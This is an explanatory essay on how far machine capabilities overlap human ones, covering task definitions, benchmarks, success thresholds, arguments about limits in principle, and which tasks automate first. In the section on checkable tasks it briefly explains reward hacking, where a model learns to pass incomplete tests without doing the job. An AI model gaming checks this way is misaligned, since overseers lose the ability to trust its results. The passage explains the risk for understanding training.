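# How far machine capabilities overlap human capabilities, and how the overlap grows

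## What it means for human and machine capabilities to overlap

People can complete one set of tasks, machines can complete another, and a growing number of tasks belong to both sets. A task here is a piece of work with a stated starting point and a standard for judging the result, such as adding up a column of figures, summarising a contract or wiring a new house. Human-only tasks are those that people can complete to that standard and machines cannot. The overlap contains the tasks that both can complete. Machine-only tasks, such as searching billions of web pages in a second, are beyond any person. Researchers who ask how far artificial intelligence (AI) has come are usually asking how much of the human set the overlap takes up and how quickly that share is rising.

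Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, drew the same picture for knowledge instead of tasks. They wrote H for what people know and M for what a machine knows, so that M ∩ H is what both know, H − M is what only people know and M − H is what only the machine knows. To find knowledge in M − H, they extracted ideas that human games did not seem to contain from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these ideas, and afterwards the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often. H can therefore grow too, though people do not always learn from machine discoveries. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, whose results have not so far given people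 new intuitions.

The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that people and machines together can do far more tasks than people can do alone. Some of those tasks are ones that neither can do alone. For example, a driver with a bulldozer can level a hill in a week, which neither a person with a shovel nor a bulldozer without a driver could do. The overlap indicates where a machine could stand in for a person, but its size is a poor guide to how much a person can gain by working with one.

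### Machines, tests and lists of work

Most of the machines in recent comparisons are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write and program on request. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that acts step by step in an environment. For example, it might open a file, run a command, read the output and choose the next step. Agents changed what computer scientists mean by a task. In *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy*, Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues (2018) describe the older idea of a task as turning an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label. An agent's task is more like a goal, such as their example "clean a room", and there may be no single correct answer to check against.

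Researchers test machines with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Fernández-Macías and colleagues use a scheme from MediaEval, a benchmarking initiative for multimedia systems, in which a benchmark has four parts: a dataset, a definition of the problem with its input and output formats, a set of correct answers, and one or more measures of how close the machine came to them. They complained that relying on benchmarks had narrowed the idea of a task to whatever a benchmark can measure. This complaint has lost some force since 2018, because some benchmarks now consist of long, interactive jobs for agents. But a benchmark is still a sample of tasks that people chose partly because they knew how to score them.

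The usual list of human capabilities is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Release 30.3 contains 18,796 task statements.

### How the rules move the border

Which region a task falls into depends on choices made before testing, such as how much work to count as one task. Labour economists define tasks as units of work activity that produce output, but Fernández-Macías and colleagues point out that this leaves open where one unit ends and how finely to divide the work. Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist does, but that it cannot do the other twenty-six tasks officially listed for the job, such as comforting a worried patient. In his work with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, he found many occupations in which machine learning could do some of the tasks, but none out of 950 in which it could do them all. That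 count predates today's language models, but an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it still falls outside the overlap if it includes even one task that machines cannot do.

The official list of an occupation's tasks depends on a cut-off. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, a task now stays on the list if its relevance rating is at least 25%; before release 29.0, the minimum was 10%. Besides the 80 occupations whose ratings were new in that release, the change affected 466 task statements in 228 others, although neither the work nor the capabilities of machines had changed.

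The date when machines count as having matched people at a task can shift by nearly two decades depending on the human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on how long machines took to pass through the range of human skill, follows computer programs for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A program called Loki played better than average in 1997, and an unbeatable one, Cepheus, appeared in 2015. Machines therefore caught up with people at this game in either 1997 or 2015, depending on which people they are compared with. The earlier date is uncertain because developers tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. Progress beyond the average was faster in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, where by the project's estimate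 programs reached the average human error rate of about 5% in 2015 and halved it two years later.

Readers can judge such claims only if the testers describe the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Some researchers settle the choices in the definition itself. In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers forecast when machines would collectively perform over 90% of economically relevant tasks, as listed in O*NET, better than the median human paid to do them in 2019. This definition specifies the unit, the baseline and the baseline's date, but not how often the machine has to succeed.

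### One job, several answers

The success threshold is the share of attempts at a task that must succeed for the machine to count as able to do it. Suppose a job consists of five tasks that together take 100 hours a month.

| Task | Hours a month | Machine's success rate | Counts at a 50% threshold | Counts at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 99% | yes | yes |
| B | 10 | 95% | yes | yes |
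| C | 20 | 80% | yes | no |
| D | 20 | 60% | yes | no |
| E | 40 | 20% | no | no |

At a 50% threshold, the machine covers four of the five tasks but only 60% of the hours, because the task it fails is the longest. At a 90% threshold, it covers two of the five tasks and 20% of the hours. A writer could therefore accurately report the overlap for this job as 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. Which figure is useful depends on how much harm a failure does and how often the people in the job succeed. If a colleague will correct the draft anyway, a 50% success rate may be enough, but for a payroll run even 95% is too low. If people get task D right half the time, a machine that gets it right 60% of the time is already more reliable at it.

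The result also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose we split task E into 30 hours of drafting, at which the machine succeeds 90% of the time, and 10 hours of negotiation, at which it succeeds 22% of the time. If both parts must succeed and they fail independently, the machine still completes the whole in about 20% of cases (0.9 × 0.22), as in the table. But at a 50% threshold, it now covers five of six tasks and 90% of the hours. The longest tasks are often the ones a machine fails, so some researchers report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a machine completes at a given success rate.

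Coverage also depends on the budget. With three independent attempts at each task, the chance of at least one success rises to 99% for task C and 94% for task D, and coverage at the 90% threshold rises from 20 hours to 60. This works only if someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded and the machine does not make the same mistake every time. It also triples the machine's running cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that can do an hour's clerical work but needs a thousand dollars of computing to do it would not meet this definition.

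Tools make the overlap harder to measure. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hernández-Orallo argues that people should take tests with the tools they normally use, including AI, just as many mathematics exams permit calculators. That seems right for finding out what people can now do. It is a poor baseline for the overlap, though, because a person who may consult the machine can do nearly everything the machine can, which by definition leaves almost no machine-only tasks. Comparing the two requires a person who has ordinary tools but not the machine being tested.

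### Three questions that sound alike

The statement that machines "can do" a task can mean that people could one day build a machine that does it, that an existing machine does it in researchers' tests, or that people already use a machine for it. Whether machines can do a given task can differ widely between these meanings, and each meaning requires different evidence.

The definition that Grace and colleagues gave their respondents concerns machines that could be built. It told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to set aside work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Measuring what existing machines can do requires tests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take people about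 an hour and a half, language models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These are tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so the figures are not shares of all human work, and they don't show whether any employer has handed the tasks over. Economists likewise distinguish exposure, a rating of whether AI could substantially speed up or perform a task, from observed use.

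The use of machines may lag behind their abilities for reasons unrelated to the machines themselves. Hernández-Orallo expects that it will one day be possible to automate most of a physician's tasks, but says that ethical objections or social pressure may prevent this from ever happening.

Experts may confuse the question of when machines could do something with the question of when people will adopt them to do it. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. Both questions used the same wording to ask about feasibility. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a surprising gap if occupations are made of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but one of their guesses is that people read the question about occupations as a question about adoption,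 despite the instruction to consider feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it describes the later date as one that requires economic deployment. The gap remained in the next round of the survey, from December 2024, when the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

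In *The AI expectations gap*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked whether people disagree more about what AI will be able to do or about the consequences. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could take on at least 80% of the work they do now, while 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in both groups. This suggests that the disagreement is more about capability than about its consequences, although the two groups were also thinking of different jobs.

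### The AI effect

People have tended to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had merely calculated by brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI, but came to be seen as ordinary engineering. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) notes that the idea of an "intelligent" task kept shifting in this way throughout the field's history.

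Chess belongs in the overlap because computers can play it, whatever that shows about their general intelligence. The critics had a point that skill at chess is weak evidence of other skills. Computers played chess at a superhuman level by the late 1990s, but as Hernández-Orallo observes, AI then needed some 20 years to reach human level at Go, a game that looks similar. He would rather score machines on underlying abilities than on single tasks.

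Observers can miss machines' progress if they don't fix the list of tasks in advance. If machines learn to do ten tasks a year from a fixed list of 100 that require intelligence, the score rises to 10, then 20, then 30. If observers instead remove each task as soon as a machine can do it, the score stays at zero until the list is empty. Grace and colleagues avoided this by carrying 32 tasks over from their 2016 survey to those of 2022 and 2023 with only minor edits, whether or not they thought machines had already achieved them. Forecasts are also hard to check without a fixed list. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the median expert judged that 21.5% of human tasks were feasible to automate at the time and that 40% would be in five years, but whether that came true depends on which tasks one counts.

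A fixed list has the opposite weakness, because it goes out of date. Brynjolfsson imagines engineers in ancient Greece who automate every job of their day, from herding sheep to bloodletting. Their machines would score 100%, but the Greeks would still have nothing like modern medicine. He also notes that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The official lists are updated as work changes. O*NET's *What's New?* page records updates to 218 occupations in the August 2026 release alone. A comparison over time therefore has to use a single, named release, and anyone who moves to a newer list should rescore the older machines on it.

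## Whether any human task is beyond machines in principle

Some tasks are human-only today simply because nobody has built a machine that can do them. Whether there are any that no machine could ever do is a different question, and most of the debate about it concerns a short argument that there are none:

1. A physical system, the brain and the rest of the body, produces everything a person does in performing a task.
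2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as we like.
3. A computer that simulated a person accurately enough, and controlled a suitable body, would perform the task as well as the person does.

If all three premises hold, some possible machine can do any task that a person can. The argument leaves open how anyone would find the right program and what resources it would need to run.

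In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers added a timeframe to an argument of this kind. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* summarizes his premises as the claims that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulated brain would be an AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it, such as a global catastrophe. The timing depends on progress in neuroscience and computing, so a reader can reject the timing and still accept that such a machine is possible.

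### Can a computer simulate a brain?

People often confuse the second premise with the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by rote with pencil and paper. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. Jack Copeland explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* that the thesis does not imply that a computer can simulate a brain, which may do things that a clerk following written instructions cannot. Turing proved that no Turing machine can produce certain patterns of input and output. Whether a complete neuroscience would need any of these patterns is still an open question.

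In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three claims about physical systems. The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical computing device computes. The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system, including one that computes nothing, to any specified accuracy. The super-bold thesis adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its entire future, such as whether the solar system will stay stable for ever. The argument about human tasks needs only the bold thesis, and only for brains and bodies. Copeland and Shagrir regard all three theses as open empirical hypotheses.

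The most elaborate challenge to these theses involves two computers in strongly curved spacetime, an arrangement unlike anything in the human brain. Together they would determine whether a given program ever stops, which no single Turing machine can do for every program. The first computer records "no" and sends the program to the second, which runs it for an endless stretch of its own time. Because of the curvature, all of that time passes within an hour for the first computer. If the program ever stops, the second computer sends a signal and the first changes its answer to "yes". Some physicists think this could work near a huge rotating black hole, though others object that the signal might destroy the computer receiving it.

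Two other challenges apply to more ordinary systems. Radioactive decay seems to be truly random, and if a random sequence is endless, almost certainly no Turing machine can generate it. But no human task requires a particular endless random sequence, and engineers can attach a random source to a computer if a task needs one. The second challenge is that most physical theories describe quantities that vary continuously, which a digital computer can only approximate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, whether a close enough approximation is feasible depends on how the system behaves and how much computing power is available. For human tasks, the approximation need not reproduce a particular person's every move. A weather model can produce realistic weather even though it cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next year. Likewise,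 a machine that does the accounts has to get them right, but it need not press the same keys as an accountant would.

### Turing's nine objections

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set aside the question of whether machines can think because he feared that defining the words would come down to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, only some of which deny a premise of the argument from physics.

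| Objection | Turing's reply | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Theological: thinking belongs to the immortal soul | This would limit God's power to give a machine a soul | Premise 1 |
| "Heads in the sand": thinking machines would be too dreadful | Its supporters need consolation more than refutation | Nothing |
| Mathematical: logic limits what any one machine can prove | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits | Premise 2 |
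| Consciousness: a machine would not feel what it wrote | We cannot check this directly in other people either | That good performance is enough |
| Disabilities: a machine could never be kind, fall in love or learn from experience | People generalise from the limited machines they have seen | The conclusion, without naming a faulty premise |
| Lady Lovelace's: a machine does only what we know how to order it to do | Machines often surprised him, and a machine could learn | The conclusion, without naming a faulty premise |
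| Continuity: nerves do not work in discrete steps | A digital computer can approximate them well enough for the game | Premise 2 |
| Informality: no rulebook covers everything people do | Laws of nature may still govern their behaviour | Premise 2, if no such laws exist |
| Extra-sensory perception: a telepathic person would win the game | Use a telepathy-proof room | Premise 1, as usually understood |

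The objections from disabilities and from Lady Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine in 1843, are partly predictions about what machines will do, and some of those predictions have failed. Machines now learn from experience, and AlphaZero arrived at chess ideas that its programmers had not given it. Turing's reply about continuity was practical. He suggested that if the questioner asks for the value of π, a digital computer can imitate a slightly imprecise analogue machine by choosing at random among values close to 3.14.

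### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, developed the mathematical objection into an argument that people can do something no computer can. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, F, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then there is a true statement about numbers, G, that F cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose considered an F that describes a computer able to prove exactly what some human mathematician can prove. They argued that the mathematician could study F, follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She could then establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the assumption that they can prove the same things. Lucas and Penrose concluded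 that no computer can match a human mathematician in this way.

The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the mathematician does not know that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. If F describes her own reasoning, she would have to know that she never contradicts herself, and people do not know this about themselves. Gottlob Frege built a system of arithmetic on axioms that he believed to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. An F that captured everything a mathematician does might also be too complicated for her to work out what G is.

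According to Copeland and Shagrir, Penrose also conjectured that some mathematical insights are beyond any Turing machine. If physical processes in the brain produce those insights, then the bold thesis about physics is false. Copeland and Shagrir call the conjecture highly controversial. Even if Penrose were right about the brain, engineers might be able to build a machine that used the same physical process, though it would not be an ordinary computer. The argument also doesn't identify any theorem that people can prove but no machine can, because another machine can have G as an extra axiom.

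### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, objected mainly to how researchers were trying to build intelligent machines. In the 1960s, they mostly wrote facts and rules into their programs as explicit symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work like this. An experienced driver sees at once which details on the road matter, without consulting rules, and Dreyfus thought this ability came from having a body, needs and a life among other people. He could accept that the brain obeys physical laws and still deny that anyone could write down a person's skills as a list of rules.

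Hubert Dreyfus was too pessimistic about computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. But programs built on hand-written rules proved brittle outside narrow problems, much as he had warned. The systems that later learned to label photographs, translate and hold a conversation did so largely by adjusting millions or billions of numbers in response to examples, without anyone having to write down the rules. Their success supports his criticism of rule-writing, but counts against the idea that tacit knowledge, the know-how people cannot put into words, is beyond computers.

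It is harder to say who was right about whether machines need a body. Language models do much office work without one, though they learned from text written by people who had bodies. Machines have gained physical dexterity more slowly, as suggested by Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. Slow progress in robotics is weak evidence that no robot could have these skills.

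### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching one string of characters with another, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle (2002) concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program works only with the form of symbols, not their meaning.

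Many philosophers reject that conclusion. One reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Who is right doesn't affect the overlap, because the thought experiment assumes that the room answers perfectly. Searle also accepted that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, though he made the mistake, which Copeland corrects, of thinking that this followed from Church's thesis. So he denied none of the three premises about performance.

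The same distinction also helps with other disputes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions common sense, creativity, understanding and consciousness as things critics say nobody can explain in computational terms. A machine without common sense will make mistakes that testers can catch, but a machine that does everything else right will score no lower for lacking consciousness.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

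More recently, the cognitive scientists van Rooij and Guest and their colleagues (2024) accepted that a human-level machine is possible in principle but argued that nobody could find one. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* offers a mathematical proof that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that only trivially small cases are practical. For example, a search whose number of steps doubles with each extra bit of input needs about a thousand steps for 10 bits and more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

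They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She has perfect data on what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs each situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves slightly more like a person than chance would. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that people might show in situation s, the program must satisfy

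Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of the situation and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as n grows. If people might do any of 3 things out of a possible 12, chance is 25% and the program has to do a little better. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver sees example inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. The solver is told that either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly.

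van Rooij and colleagues then reason by contradiction. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method.

1. Give her method the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the inputs as "situations" and the digits as "behaviours".
2. Run it several times and test each resulting program on new examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

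This procedure would be fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. The paper concludes that no fast learning method exists, and that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail to match human behaviour even approximately.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the meaning of D changes during the proof. At first, D stands for the way people behave. When the proof uses examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that resemble nothing people do. The proof then establishes that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms. To show the problem, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, the photograph-labelling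 contest. The same steps would then "prove" that labelling those photographs is intractable, although programs learned to do it years ago. They would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and writers mostly produce recognisable sentences. A learning method can exploit such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, have a design that suits natural images. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij stated the theorem more narrowly, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption.

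Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by arguing that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as its worst cases, since people with pencil and paper can carry out complicated algorithms. He answers that nobody has shown that people can execute arbitrary algorithms, and that learning the behaviour may become much easier if the data include their intermediate steps. Hiding the steps can make learning impossible, but not in an interesting way. For example, no method could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

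His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Even a sound proof would not settle how far machine and human capabilities overlap, because a machine can do a task well without behaving like a person. AlphaZero's best chess moves would count as errors if the goal were to copy human players. Current language models answer many questions sensibly, while a random string of letters is almost never a sensible answer. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows with n, but it makes it hard to believe that current systems fail even Dr Ingenia's low standard.

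### Limits of current methods

The claim that no machine could do a task is much stronger than the claim that current methods will not produce one that can. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, makes the weaker claim about language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that making them larger would not be enough for human-level intelligence. They break their input into discrete pieces, which suits text better than video, and he thought they had very limited ways of comparing possible courses of action before choosing one. He proposed instead a machine that learns to predict how the world will change, ignores details that nobody could predict, and uses its predictions to plan.

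LeCun's proposal assumes that machines can reach human level by some route, so he disagrees with Lucas and Penrose. Part of his criticism is out of date, because developers have since trained language models to work through long problems step by step and try different approaches, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. His doubts about whether these models can learn how the physical world behaves are harder to assess, and text-based tests such as those of Mertens and colleagues can't settle them. If he is right, only humans will be able to do some tasks until researchers find a better method.

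### Tasks that only a person may do

Some tasks are judged partly by who does them. One example is jury service, which Grace and colleagues left out of their survey.

The law often bars machines from human roles. A security camera may record a robbery more accurately than any bystander, but it cannot be a witness, because a witness must be able to swear to tell the truth and go to prison for lying. The US Constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old. A program can check the design of a bridge, but the engineer who signs the drawings is legally responsible for them. These are limits on what society accepts from machines, since legislators could remove them without any change in the machines. Courts already hold companies liable, even though companies are not human beings.

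In sport, the limit on machines is that spectators want to see what a person can do, which a better machine would not change. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter and a computer plays better chess than any person, yet people still watch humans race and play chess.

Human company is less clear-cut. A machine might satisfy someone who wants a pleasant conversation in the evening, but a person who wants to spend it with a friend who cares about them is asking for more than the right words. Searle's question about what lies behind the words does matter here. If machines cannot care about anyone, that limits what they can provide, and a test of conversation would not detect this limit.

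Researchers measuring the overlap can often separate the work from the status of the person who does it. A judge reads the filings, looks up earlier cases and drafts a decision, and testers can score a machine on each of these tasks. Only the power to bind the parties comes from the judge's office, so how much of the job counts as human-only depends on how finely researchers divide the job into tasks.

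## Which tasks machines take over early and which late

Machines could add a column of figures decades before they could label a photograph. Since the 1950s, researchers have looked for a rule that explains this order and predicts which tasks will come next. Most of their rules fitted the machines of the day but failed when engineers found a new way to build them.

### Fitts's list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a future air traffic control system. He and his nine co-authors wanted to know which jobs to give to people and which to machines, so they compared what each did better at the time. Their list, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, had 11 entries:

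| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
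| Judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines people might build later, and they were right to be cautious about the tasks they listed as human strengths. For example, they noted that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, from examples to general rules. Machine learning systems now do this routinely. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the 11 comparisons to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents, who thought machines had also overtaken humans at detection, perception and long-term memory. These were opinions, not measurements, and they predate today's language models. But humans have not overtaken machines at any of the tasks originally listed as machine strengths.

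The list still helps engineers divide up some physical work. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a person and a robot shared a task that required accurate positioning and controlled force. They did better when the person handled position and the robot handled force than with the roles reversed. Participants also found this arrangement more useful and satisfying than doing both themselves.

A more serious problem with using the list as a forecast is that engineers can usually automate a task once someone has described exactly how to do it, so people keep the tasks nobody can describe. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that if we cannot build a machine to perform some human function, this only shows how little we understand about how people perform it. On that view, the left-hand column mostly listed abilities that psychologists could not yet explain.

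### Tacit knowledge and routine work

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why so much work had been hard to automate. Programmers had to write down every step, and for many tasks nobody knew the steps.

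In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks, whether manual or mental, and make workers more productive at non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, whether or not people find it dull. They classed bookkeeping and sorting as routine, and medical diagnosis, legal writing and truck driving as non-routine.

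The theory fitted the late twentieth century well. Autor and colleagues found that US industries that computerised came to need less routine work and more non-routine mental work. These shifts explained 30% to 40% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Much of the change happened within occupations that kept the same name.

It fitted less well once programs could learn tacit knowledge from examples. Language models now draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses, and Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020.

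### Bottlenecks and suitability for machine learning

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University tried to update the rule in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They expected machine learning to take over many non-routine tasks, but identified three bottlenecks that would hold it back:

- perception and manipulation, such as working with one's hands in a cramped space
- creative intelligence, such as coming up with original ideas
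- social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) used O*NET ratings of three bottlenecks to computerisation: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation. It scored 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Creativity was the first to stop being a bottleneck. By 2022, programs could produce illustrations and passable stories from a short description. Social intelligence is now only a partial barrier, because language models can hold a conversation and argue a case. Perception and manipulation remain the strongest bottleneck, though the evidence below shows that machines are quickly getting better at perceiving what is on a screen.

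Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell published a more detailed set of criteria in the journal *Science* in 2017. They considered a task suitable for machine learning if:

- it turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs
- large sets of examples exist or people can create them
- there is clear feedback on whether the result is good
- it doesn't need long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense
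- nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision
- some errors are acceptable
- the patterns do not change quickly
- it doesn't require special dexterity or mobility.

This was a good description of programs that learned from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The criterion about reasoning and common sense soon became outdated, because language models later learned to work through long problems in many subjects. The criteria about feedback and dexterity are still useful.

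In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters repeatedly make the mistake of assuming that future AI will be a better version of present AI. His example is the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which did not include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. By 2025, all four were among the most prominent uses of AI. Erdil also criticises Frey and Osborne for writing that computers can only do what a programmer can specify. This is a little unfair, because they went on to describe how machine learning was loosening that limit. His broader point applies equally to the rule that AI researchers use most now.

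### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

That rule says that verifiable tasks, whose results someone or some program can check quickly and reliably, fall first. It comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. For a language model, one common version works roughly like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, say 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
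3. The training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the steps in attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.
5. It repeats this for thousands of other problems.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with a version that also divides each result by the spread of the scores. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems it can already solve some of the time.

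The checker has to be accurate, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. If a program's tests miss an important case, the model may learn to pass the tests without doing the job. The checker also has to be fast. If an expert needed an hour to mark each attempt, marking 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems would take 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work.

Mathematics and code meet these conditions unusually well. A computer can compare an answer with the known one, or run a program's tests, in seconds, and a wrong attempt does no damage. Law is harder because nobody can give a model immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. A plumbing repair is easy to check for leaks, but every attempt takes time and a failed one may flood the kitchen. Developers therefore need both a way to check results and a fast, safe way for the model to practise, such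 as a realistic simulation.

The evidence for the rule is hard to interpret because researchers mostly test models on tasks that a program can score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that developers can also train models on any such task. Such tests may therefore overestimate how well models do real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole. This fits the rule, but part of the difference may be because the automatic tests were too lenient.

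Several findings would count against the rule, such as a group of tasks that are easy to check and practise but that models still can't do after heavy training. Easy checking does not guarantee easy solving. For the problems computer scientists call NP-complete, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. These problems are only a weak counterexample because people find the large cases hard too.

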